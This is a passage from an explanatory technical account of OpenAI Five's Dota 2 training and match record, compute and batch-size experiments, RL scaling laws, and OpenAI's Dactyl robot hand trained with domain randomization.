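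Enlarging the network takes more care. New units in an ordinary layer get random incoming weights, so that they differ from each other, and outgoing weights of zero, so that they don't affect the next layer at first. This doesn't work in an LSTM, because its units feed back into one another. When the team doubled the LSTM from 2,048 units to 4,096, it gave the new connections small random weights, as large as possible without visibly lowering the agent's rating. The doubling increased the network's parameter count from 44 million to 157 million.

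The team had to introduce new actions gradually. In Dota 2, a player can spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called buyback. A script originally decided when to use it. When the team handed the decision to the network all at once, the network made worse choices than the script, and the agents adapted their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The team then gave the network control in a small share of practice games and slowly raised the share to 100%.

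At first people had to work out by hand which parameters to keep. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this by tracing which parameters each input touches in the old and new networks. They tested the method by adding 12 inputs per hero to the network that had beaten OG, the world champions, in April 2019. The method carried over 98.68% of the parameters, and the faster of its two versions took about 38 seconds on an ordinary processor.

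Surgery could add parts to the network but not easily remove them, so obsolete parts accumulated. One was a set of 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. A team member debugging a failed surgery set them all to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Changing the same parameters in random directions always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues could not explain why setting them to zero helped.

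OpenAI estimated that restarting training after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though the team would have made fewer changes if it had needed to restart each time. Surgery also limited the agent's skill. Rerun, which OpenAI later trained from scratch with the final settings, ended up stronger.

### The match record

According to OpenAI, the agents first beat the hand-written bot in April 2018. In May they were evenly matched with a team of OpenAI employees of about average strength. In June they won two of their first three games against an amateur team better than 93% of players, and two of their first three against a semi-professional team. OpenAI had expected to lose both series soundly. The table shows the later matches against strong opponents that Berner and colleagues list.

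| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming, at The International | 0–1 |
| August 23, 2018 | Chinese star players, at The International | 0–1 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
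| April 13, 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

The team that played OpenAI Five on August 5 ranked above 99.95% of players, and OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third game, with the organizers' permission, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up for OpenAI Five. The network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game started (OpenAI, 2018), and it lost after 36 minutes.

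Through that August, OpenAI Five's recorded wins all took less than 32 minutes, and its losses all took more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe its early style of play as a gamble on large group fights, which brought quick wins if it worked but left the agents unable to recover if they fell behind. At The International, paiN Gaming survived the early pressure and won after about 50 minutes, and the Chinese team did the same in about 45.

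A change in the courier rule is a second possible explanation for the losses. In the earlier matches each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which constantly delivered healing items, so the heroes could attack without going home to recover. For The International, OpenAI switched to the normal rule of one courier per team, which enemies can kill, and the agents had only six days of training with it. In OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the company blamed the losses on too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts, and said it did not think the courier change was responsible. The agents' loss to Team Secret under the old rule supports that view. It also didn't help that the team kept changing the learning rate (the size of each update) by hand in the last few days, hoping for a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues later listed this among their bloopers.

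By October the agents could win long games too. Two of their three wins against Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes. Berner and colleagues write that the later agents avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement between August and April to "8x more training compute". By August the agents had played about 10,000 years of Dota 2 over one and a half months, and by April they had played about 45,000 years over ten months. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but these games used the April rules, which the August version had never trained on.

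The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time, because the team also doubled the size of the LSTM three days after the second defeat and gave the agents new observations, items and actions before they played OG. The bigger network probably explains why compute grew eightfold while the amount of play grew only four and a half times.

OG had won The International in 2018, but one ranking placed it 11th by April 2019. Irpan didn't think this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had already beaten several other professional teams and he saw no reason it couldn't beat the top-ranked ones with enough training. The first game against OG lasted 38 minutes and the second 21. At the same event, two mixed teams of people and agents played each other. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves, and OpenAI was surprised by how well they cooperated with human teammates.

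### The public Arena

People had found ways to beat the one-on-one bot once enough of them tried, so OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five from April 18 to 21, 2019. In the event, called Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42.

People abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses:

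4,075 / (4,075 + 42) ≈ 99.0%

This lower figure is probably a little too low. Berner and colleagues say that people often left when they were losing, and only a few games are likely to have ended for technical or personal reasons. Both percentages depend on who signed up, and most of those players were not professionals. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that the first human win came after 459 games. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

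The losses are more informative about whether people could exploit the system. One team won ten games in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would do that only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found something that worked. ONE Esports describes it as split-pushing, or attacking in several lanes at once so that the defenders have to divide. This made sense against agents that relied heavily on group fights.

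Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works against hand-programmed bots. That is fair, since only 29 of 3,193 teams succeeded, but the players had just four days. After losing to OpenAI Five, OG's captain N0tail said that his team would surely win at least one of five more games, and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. Irpan reported that N0tail thought the agents had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision. OpenAI retired the system as a competitor that month, so OG never played the fifty games.

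### Was the contest fair?

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collects the complaints about OpenAI Five, which are mostly about its reactions, its access to the game and the simplified rules.

In June 2018 the agents reacted in about 80 milliseconds, much faster than people. Brockman explained the calculation to The Register (*What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018). The agents received an observation every fourth frame, so on average they learned of an event one and a half frames after it happened, and they could respond on the next frame. At 33 milliseconds per frame, the total delay of two and a half frames was 82.5 milliseconds. That July, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds and reported no visible change in play, because the agents' strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes.

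The final version of OpenAI Five reacted in 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Berner and colleagues cite 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and a player in the middle of a game is probably slower. The agents also had advantages that the average doesn't measure, since they were never distracted and all five received new information at the same moment. The researcher Mike Cook, whose comments Canaan and colleagues summarize, noticed that agents with a 200-millisecond delay still interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. Irpan found the play against OG more believable, closer to that of a person with excellent mechanical skill.

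The complaint about access is harder to answer. At every step, OpenAI Five received in full the information that a human player has to gather by moving the camera and clicking on units. The agents could also calculate the exact range of their attacks. A Motherboard article called this "basically cheating" and compared the agents to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". OpenAI replied that people could access the same information, that it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that rendering the screen for every practice game would have taken thousands more GPUs. Irpan had no problem with the agents' access.

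These are good reasons for the design, but they don't show how much the advantage helped. Berner and colleagues did not believe it significantly biased the comparison with people, but they reported no experiment to test this. DeepMind came closer to testing the effect with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent. Canaan and colleagues recount that AlphaStar beat two professionals while it could observe the whole visible map at once. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera as people do, and this version lost its live match against one of them. A single match proves little, but it suggests that access to game information can matter at the professional level. Cook also warned that great skill in team fights could make an agent look better at the rest of the game than it is.

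Before August 18, 2018, the agents may have used information that no human player could get. Berner and colleagues report in their log of changes that the team removed some "cheating" observations that day, four days before the agents' first match at The International. The games against OG are not affected, since they came eight months later.

OpenAI addressed most of the complaints about simplified rules by lifting restrictions. In June 2018 both teams had to play the same five heroes, and nobody could fight Roshan, turn invisible or place wards, items that let a team watch distant parts of the map. OpenAI dropped these restrictions in July and the extra couriers in August. It made little progress in adding heroes. After The International it trained the system with as many as 25, and play with the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players, but it wasn't improving fast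 enough to be ready for the match against OG.

OpenAI thought that more work would solve this. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but the experiment covered only the early stages of training, well below professional level. The 25-hero attempt is a better guide to how hard it would have been to reach professional level with more heroes, and it fell short for reasons that OpenAI did not have time to investigate. Irpan also regretted the limit because strategies that work among 17 heroes may not work in the full game, so professionals had less to learn from watching.

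## What more compute bought in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues plot OpenAI Five's rating against the compute it had used, but the curve is hard to interpret because the team kept changing the agent and the game. They rated every past version under the final rules, which put the older versions at a disadvantage. They think this disadvantage partly explains why the curve bends around 600 petaflop/s-days, when the team gave the network control of buyback and moved to a new version of the game.

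Better evidence comes from smaller experiments in which OpenAI changed one thing at a time, from Rerun, and from later attempts to fit formulas to this kind of training.

### The total

Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute by its match against OG, plus or minus about 50, an error estimate they call "very crude". The total was about 820 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. At the time of the match, OpenAI gave a figure of 800. Berner and colleagues calculated their figure by splitting the run at each major change, then multiplying the number of updates in each stretch by the number of GPUs and the operations each GPU performed per update.

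The agent trained for 180 days of the ten months because the team often had to restart or go back to an earlier version. The team reported using batches 50 to 150 times larger than AlphaGo's, a network 20 times larger and training 25 times longer.

The total also depends on a counting convention. If the team had discarded the network after five months and started again, it would have used the same computers for the same ten months, but the usual method would have counted only the second half. Rerun's total doesn't have this problem, because the team trained it from start to finish without surgery.

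### Bigger batches

OpenAI both trained for longer and used more machines at once. Using more machines meant averaging each update over a larger batch, and Berner and colleagues measured the benefit in runs that lasted about a week each and covered only early training. Their baseline used 64 GPUs to update the network, with a batch of 122,880 time steps, an eighth the size of Rerun's. To double the batch, they doubled the number of these GPUs and of the machines that played the games and chose the actions, so each update used about twice as much compute.

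They compared the runs by how many successive versions of the network it took to reach a given TrueSkill rating T:

speedup(T) = (versions the baseline needed) / (versions the larger batch needed)

Making the batch eight times larger sped up training to a rating of 175 by a factor of about 2.5. An eightfold speedup would have kept the total compute the same, but with a speedup of 2.5, reaching that rating took about 8/2.5 = 3.2 times as much compute. On average, each doubling of the batch cut the training time by about a quarter and raised the total compute by nearly half.

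That is a poor choice for a team that only wants to save money, but it can make sense when time is short. Rerun took about two months with the larger batch, and Berner and colleagues estimate it would have taken five with the smaller one. Time mattered to OpenAI because its matches had fixed dates and Valve kept changing the game. The team also needed the results of one experiment before it could choose the next.

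The researchers suspect that the smaller batch would have taken longer than five months. The speedup grew with the rating, and a rating of 175 comes early in the training of an agent that ended above 250. But they did not test this, and call their results inconclusive for most of the training. They also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have limited the speedup from larger batches. They ran most settings only once and estimated the effect of chance from four repeats of the baseline, whose ratings differed by about 2 points.

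### Stale data and reused data

PPO works best when it trains on games that the current network has just played. Some delay is unavoidable in a system spread over thousands of machines, and Berner and colleagues expected a short one to be harmless because each update was so small. They tested this by holding the records of play in a queue before using them for training. A delay of about eight versions of the network slowed learning considerably, although it was only a few minutes in a run of several months. The final system kept the delay to one version or less.

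Reusing data also hurt training. The team cut the number of machines playing games to a half, a quarter and an eighth, while the optimizers kept running at full speed. When each sample was used two or three times on average, training could take twice as long. With an eighth of the machines, each sample was used about six times, and the agent seems to have stopped improving at a rating below 75, worse than the hand-written bot's.

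The best run in this set had twice the usual number of machines playing games, so the optimizers never used much of the data. The optimizers drew samples at random, which meant they could use the same sample more than once. If the draws are independent and each sample is used once on average, about 37% of samples are never used and 26% are used more than once. Producing extra games reduces the repeats. The gain was small, and Berner and colleagues thought the cost of the extra machines was significant.

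OpenAI's researchers conclude that "high quality data matters even more than compute consumed". This is true for compute as they define it, but producing fresh data also takes compute. Playing the games and choosing the actions accounted for about 60% of OpenAI Five's running costs. Using half as many machines for this would cut the running costs by 30%, but if training then took twice as long, the whole run would cost 40% more. The experiment also reduced both the number and the variety of games, so it can't show how much of the damage came from repetition.

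The team did not need perfectly fresh data either. In one test, they made the machines wait for each other so that every sample came from the current network and was used only once. This run learned about as much per version as the normal system, but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

Berner and colleagues regard the algorithm's need for so much fresh play as a weakness, since it can usefully make only a couple of small updates from each piece of experience. Using more machines compensated for this limitation but did not remove it.

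### Longer horizons

To test whether the agent could use rewards far in the future, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training with different horizons, and played the resulting agents against the original. Longer horizons raised the win rate up to the longest they tried, in the range of 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains got smaller. A 12-minute horizon corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9998.

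This took no new algorithm, contrary to what many researchers had expected in 2017. The team only had to change one number, at least for an agent that was already good. But because the rewards were shaped, an agent seldom had to wait ten minutes for any feedback. The small version that was rewarded only for winning is a harder test, and it learned to play well with a horizon of about an hour.

The longest horizons did not matter much for strength. OpenAI Five's horizon eventually reached 840 seconds, but Rerun became the stronger player with a horizon of at most 360 seconds.

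### Rerun

After the match against OG, Berner and colleagues trained Rerun from scratch to find out how much time surgery had saved and whether the final code and settings could reproduce the result.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for updates, petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| GPUs updating the network | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Processor cores playing games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
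| Batch, in time steps | 983,040 to 3,145,728 | 983,040 |
| Horizon, in seconds | 60 to 840 | 180 to 360 |

The team changed only four settings during Rerun: the learning rate, the horizon, team spirit and a bonus for trying varied actions. Rerun's rating passed 210 by day 13 and 245 by day 33. It eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training.

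Berner and colleagues give inconsistent dates for this run. Their main text dates it from May 18 to June 12, 2019, which is 25 days, but they also say it took two months, and an appendix gives the end date as July 12. The July date is probably right, because their list of settings includes a change on day 42.

Rerun is good evidence that the method works at this scale. RL runs often failed by chance, as Irpan had found even on a simple task. If OpenAI Five had depended on a lucky start or on manual adjustments that couldn't be repeated, a fresh run with a simpler schedule would probably have fallen short. One repeat by the same team isn't enough to establish how often such runs fail.

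The same result shows how much the team's knowledge helped. Rerun used the same learning algorithm as the original run and about a fifth of the compute, but produced a better player. It needed even less compute to match the original's skill. By day 42 of about 55, Rerun had reached a rating of 258, already above the version that beat OG. Assuming a steady rate, it had used about 115 petaflop/s-days by then, less than a sixth of the original total.

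Savings of this kind are called algorithmic progress, which Hernandez and Brown (2020) define as a fall in the compute needed to reach a past level of performance. Their paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or rose by a factor of about 1.7 per year. Rerun saved a factor of five in about a year, but this overstates its algorithmic progress. Much of the saving came from avoiding the original run's failed experiments with its settings, its training on outdated versions of the game, and the obsolete parts its network had carried for months.

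During the longer run, the team learned which observations, settings and network design to use, so it would also be wrong to conclude that OpenAI could have used only 150 petaflop/s-days in the first place. This fits Sutskever's 2017 argument that researchers find better methods by running large experiments. It fits less well with the view that scale matters and ideas don't, since the longer run, which began without those lessons, used five times the compute and produced the weaker agent.

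In the original run, the team added an item called Divine Rapier after five months. Rerun had it from the start, and Berner and colleagues found that the item could push the agents into a harmful feedback loop.

### How large a batch is worth using

At OpenAI, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei also worked with the Dota team to explain, in general terms, why Dota 2 could use batches of a million steps or more when most tasks could not. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) starts from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would improve the network fastest. Each sample gives a noisy estimate of this direction, and a batch averages the estimates.

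If a network has a single parameter whose true gradient is 1, and estimates from individual samples have a standard deviation of 100 around it, a batch of 100 samples has a typical error of 10, so the update is mostly noise. With 10,000 samples the error is 1, as large as the gradient itself. With a million it is 0.1, but that takes a hundred times as much compute and can't make the step much better. Somewhere around 10,000 samples, adding more stops being worth the extra compute.

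The gradient noise scale expresses this turning point for a network of any size:

B_noise ≈ (sum of the variances of the gradient's components) / (squared length of the true gradient)

In the example it is 100²/1² = 10,000. This simplified version is easy to measure during training. The full version also accounts for how sharply the gradient changes from place to place.

From this, McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for the trade-off between time and data. Let S be the number of updates a run needs to reach some level of skill, and E the number of samples. S_min is the fewest updates that would do with an enormous batch, and E_min the fewest samples that would do with a tiny one. Then

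(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min, where E_min is the minimum number of samples a run needs and S_min is the minimum number of updates. A run at that batch size takes twice both minimums. Doubling the batch nearly halves the training time with almost no extra compute when the batch is well below B_crit, but mostly wastes compute when it is well above.

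They tested the theory by training with many batch sizes, choosing the best learning rate for each. The table compares some of their results. Batch sizes are in frames or observations for the games and in images for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

| Task | Noise scale early in training | Average noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
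| ImageNet | 4,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Dota 2, one-on-one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 2, five-on-five | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The noise scale predicted the critical batch size only roughly, and for one-on-one Dota 2 it was too low by a factor of ten. But critical batch sizes ranged from tens to millions across the tasks McCandlish and colleagues studied, so even a rough prediction is useful. Their estimate for the five-player game is weaker than the others. They couldn't do the full set of runs, so they took the Dota team's batch size as a lower bound. Training worked with batches of that size, but they could still have been larger than was efficient.

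The formula also helps explain why Berner and colleagues got less speedup than they had hoped. Rearranged, it is S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B). Making the batch eight times larger than 122,880 gave a speedup of 2.5, which implies a critical size of about 270,000 steps, so the larger batch was well above the critical size. This estimate is much closer to the early noise scale in the table than to the average. If the critical size did climb to 24 million, even a batch of 3 million would have needed only about an eighth more data than the minimum. That supports the guess that returns improve later in training, but only loosely, because Berner and colleagues count a step with five heroes as one and McCandlish and colleagues may count each hero separately.

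McCandlish and colleagues also found that the noise scale for Dota 2 was about a thousand times that of Atari games, while the number of updates did not increase as much. Much of the extra compute for a harder task could therefore run in parallel. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) presented this as removing one possible limit on the growth of AI systems. If harder tasks had needed a thousand times more sequential updates, adding machines would not have helped. The theory describes how quickly a run reaches a given level of skill, but does not predict what level more compute can reach.

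The work led directly into research on language models. All three authors also contributed to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which used the critical batch size in its formulas and found that it depended on how well the model predicted text, not on the model's size. *Power Lines* (2025) described the critical batch size as fundamentally a function of the amount of training data.

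### Scaling laws for game-playing agents

A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes with compute, data or the size of the network. It is often a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Power laws had worked well for language models, which are measured during training by how accurately they predict text. Scores in games are less regular. In the space shooter StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20.

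*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. It defines an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same score. Suppose a small network needs 5 units of compute to reach a score of 10, a medium one needs 3 and a large one needs 8. Every agent in that family that scores 10 then has an intrinsic performance of 3 units.

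With this measure, they could fit the same formula to several games:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters and E the number of steps of play. The other symbols are constants fitted to each game. The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows and the second as the agent plays more, so whichever is larger holds performance back. Using the formula, they could work out how best to divide a budget between a larger network and more play. The best network size grows as

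N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E))

where C is compute.

The Dota 2 experiments used the one-on-one game and trained networks with PPO. The networks had LSTMs of 8 to 4,096 units, and each was trained once, for between 13.6 and 82.6 billion steps. The best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.76, so with ten times the compute, the best choice is a network about 5.8 times larger, trained on 1.7 times as much play. One version of the fit gave exponents of 0.183 for network size (α_N) and 0.569 for amount of play (α_E), which lead to nearly the same result.

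Intrinsic performance is defined to rise in step with compute for the best choice of network, so it can't show that compute improves play. But for Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues also fitted the formula to TrueSkill ratings. In the simplest fit, each extra point took about 55% more compute, so each doubling of compute added 1.6 points. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the effect Brockman remembered, that the bot kept getting better each time the team doubled its processors.

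The simple fit did not match the data at the highest ratings. Hilton and colleagues suspected that their family of networks had a maximum rating, but two ways of estimating it gave 35 and 54. They had too little data from strong agents to choose between the estimates.

They also warn against relying on exact exponents. They trained each Dota 2 network only once and took measurements at different points in that run, although a separate run for each budget would have been more accurate. Their exponents ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 across all games and test tasks. A careful later measurement for language models gave about 0.5, and they could not rule out that the true value is 0.5 everywhere. The Dota 2 formula covers networks of up to 2.1 million parameters, whose best budget is about 0.035 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five used roughly 22,000 times as much compute on a harder game, so the formula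 is no guide to whether its network was the right size.

In one experiment, they tested how the length of the horizon affects the amount of data needed. They turned handwritten digit recognition into an RL task and varied the horizon, meaning how many later rewards each answer got credit for, from 1 to 256. The data needed was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. In this simple case, a longer horizon required more data but no new method. The task left out much of what makes long games difficult, because one answer had no effect on the next digit and the agent never had to discover a long sequence of useful actions.

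Hilton and colleagues also crudely estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of practice to play one-on-one Dota 2 as well as a network of unlimited size would after 5 billion steps of training, and that people learn from 100 to 1,000 times less play than such a network. Larger networks alone would therefore not have closed the gap, at least when training from scratch.

A formula that fits past results may still fail to predict new ones. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026). They used A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO, to train agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. They gave each agent an Elo rating, based on how often it scored higher than other agents on the same levels, instead of using the raw score.

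They fitted the law to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and then tested it on larger ones. Ten times the compute added about 241 Elo points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, enough to beat an agent trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five. The predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points with ten times more compute than in the fitted runs, and about 11 points too high with a hundred times more. The agents performed only as well as the formula predicted for agents with less than half their compute, though the Craftax agent scored 54.0%, against a previous best of 20.6%. It played 135 billion frames, while the previous best agent had played 4 billion.

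These results are better evidence for predictable returns in RL than anything from the Dota 2 project, because Zheng and colleagues made their predictions before the large runs. But their largest runs used only about 1/6,700 of OpenAI Five's compute, and they doubt that one law can cover every game. In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at a compute budget of 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. They think that at the middle budget the agents were replacing fighting, which they had learned first, with the more rewarding skill of finding a way into the dungeon. Swapping one skill for another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller network did better because it could play more games with the same compute.

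## Dactyl: turning a block with a robot hand in 2018

In July 2018, a month after announcing OpenAI Five, OpenAI presented Dactyl, a system that learned to turn a block with a simulated hand and then did the same with a real one. A Dota 2 agent trains in the same game it will later play, but Dactyl trained in a simulator that only approximated the real hand. OpenAI trained it with the code it had written for Dota 2, so Dactyl offers some evidence on whether large-scale RL is useful outside games.

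### The task

OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a humanoid robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. Motors in its base move the joints by pulling on tendons. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control.

In each trial, the system had to turn a block on the hand's palm to one randomly chosen orientation after another without dropping it. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, counted a target orientation as reached when the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of it. The trial ended when the system dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

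The rewards were shaped, as in Dota 2. At every step, the agent earned the number of radians by which it had brought the block closer to the target. It earned another 5 for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the block. It acted every 80 milliseconds, with a discount factor of 0.998, so its horizon was

H = 0.08 / (1 − 0.998) = 40 seconds

In training, an attempt ended if the agent took more than 8 seconds to reach a target. The horizon therefore covered at least five targets, and the agent could benefit from finishing one turn with the block well placed for the next.

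### Why practice in a simulator usually fails on a robot

The final policy needed about a hundred years of practice, which no physical hand could provide. A simulator can provide it, but a policy trained there can come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Roboticists call the difference between simulator and robot the reality gap.

OpenAI's simulator had many inaccuracies. It applied force directly to the joints, while the real hand pulls on tendons that stretch and go slack. It treated every object as perfectly rigid, but the real fingertips are rubber. Friction is hard to measure and changes as the hand wears.

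The team first made the simulator as accurate as it reasonably could. It recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and adjusted 264 settings until the simulated joints moved in much the same way. It then randomly varied the simulator around these calibrated values, a method called domain randomization. The simulator drew new physics values at the start of each attempt and kept them throughout. The table gives some of the ranges.

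| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% of the standard value |
| Mass of the block and of the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping of the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |
| Gravity, in each direction | Random error, typically 0.4 m/s² |

The team also added faults that the basic simulator lacked. In each attempt, every motor had a 50% chance of being set to respond one step late the whole time. The tendons had some slack, random forces nudged the block, and position readings were noisy or briefly froze.

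A policy trained with only one value of friction can rely on that value. If it has to succeed across a range of values, it needs a way of handling the block that works for all of them, and that may also work on the real hand. This isn't guaranteed, because no setting of the simulator reproduces a soft fingertip. The random nudges and noise were meant to make the policy robust to that kind of error too.

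This robustness takes a lot of training. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with it, or 1.5 hours and 50 hours on their computers. Domain randomization therefore uses extra compute to improve transfer, the policy's ability to use on the robot what it learned in the simulator. The team didn't need to know the exact friction of the fingers, because it had enough compute to train for every plausible value.

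Other researchers had already used domain randomization to fly drones, and OpenAI had used it to locate objects in camera images. In its 2018 announcement of Dactyl, *Learning dexterity*, OpenAI said it wanted to see whether "scaling up domain randomization" could solve a task far beyond existing robotics methods.

### The three networks

Dactyl's policy received only 22 numbers at each step: the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The team accidentally left out the block's current orientation, but this made little difference. The policy then chose one of 11 possible movements for each of 20 joint controls. The sizes of its layers imply about 3 million parameters, compared with 159 million in the final OpenAI Five.

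Like OpenAI Five, the policy contained an LSTM. Its memory helped because the physics stayed fixed during an attempt, so the policy could infer from the first few movements whether the block was heavy or a finger slow. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested whether the LSTM stored such information. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could tell from its state in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although block size varied by only 5% either way. OpenAI later described this combination of varied environments and memory as meta-learning, because the policy learns during training how to adapt to the conditions it meets.

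A second network estimated the value of each state, as PPO requires. This value network is needed only during training, so it could use information that the robot would never have. It received exact positions, the angles and speeds of all the joints, and the speed of the block. This information made it easier to evaluate the policy's moves, while the policy still learned to work with what the real sensors could provide. Andrychowicz and colleagues took the idea from a 2017 paper by Pinto and others.

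The team left out some of the hand's sensors, including the touch sensors in its fingertips. Their readings also depend on temperature and air pressure, which would have been difficult to simulate. OpenAI got better results using only a few sensors that it could model well.

The third network estimated the position and orientation of the block from the images of three ordinary cameras. The team trained it separately from the other two, entirely on computer-generated images with random lighting, colors and camera positions. Its average error was 5 degrees and 9 millimeters on real images, compared with 2.7 degrees and 3 millimeters on images like those it had trained on. Even with this network, Dactyl still relied on a motion-capture system to track markers on its fingertips.

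The robotics team trained its networks with Rapid, the Dota team's system for running PPO on many machines. The team reused the learning algorithm and training code "without any modifications", though OpenAI said the network design, environment and settings were different. The run used 6,144 processor cores to simulate the hand and 8 GPUs to update the networks. This was a lot for a robotics project at the time but less than a tenth of what OpenAI Five used.

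### Results on the real hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues gave each policy ten trials on the robot and 100 in the simulator.

| Task | Median in simulation | Median on the robot | Ten trials on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, motion capture | 50 | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| Block, motion capture, wrist locked | 50 | 28.5 | 50, 43, 32, 29, 29, 28, 19, 13, 12, 9 |
| Block, cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 46, 28, 26, 15, 13, 10, 8, 3, 2, 1 |
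| Octagonal prism, motion capture | 30 | 5 | 27, 15, 8, 8, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

These numbers count successes in a row. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) wrongly reported that the hand succeeded "just 13 out of 50 times". If every rotation is equally likely to fail, a median of 13 in a row means that about 95% of rotations succeed, or one failure in roughly 19. In the simulator, at least half of the trials reached the limit of 50, which implies no more than one failure in about 70. So the policy worked on the robot but failed nearly four times as often as in simulation, and perhaps more, since the limit of 50 may mask a lower failure rate in simulation.

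Ten trials are too few for fine comparisons. The difference between 13 with motion capture and 11.5 with cameras means very little. Even the better result with the wrist locked is uncertain, since by a standard rank test two equally good policies would differ this much about one time in six. Locking the wrist could plausibly have helped, because the hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down. But the locked-wrist policy was also trained differently, because the team could not train it from scratch and adapted an existing policy instead.

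Breakages made testing harder. The wrist joint that carried the most weight broke most often. Each repair took time and slightly changed the robot, so the team collected the four sets of trials at different times. Other faults were unrelated to learning. Corners of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator left out. One engineer kept getting better results than his colleagues with the same policy, which the team traced to a timing bug that his faster laptop masked.

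The tests with other shapes show how much the method depended on people choosing the right things to vary. For the prism, the team retrained the block policy with the same randomization. OpenAI wrote that it achieved "high performance", which overstates a median of 5 rotations in a row. With a sphere, the system managed only a few. The team suspected this was because it had not randomized how objects roll, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to flaws such as the screw holes.

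### What more hardware did

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained the policy with different amounts of hardware. They changed the number of GPUs and CPU cores together and kept the batch size per GPU fixed, so a run with eight times the hardware also had eight times the total batch size.

With 1 GPU and 768 cores as the starting point, eight times the hardware reached 20 successes in a row about 5.5 times faster. Doubling it again, to 16 GPUs and 12,288 cores, reached 40 in a row about 1.8 times faster than the standard set-up. Returns diminished after that. Dividing the increase in hardware by the speedup gives the change in total compute:

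8 / 5.5 ≈ 1.45 and 2 / 1.8 ≈ 1.11

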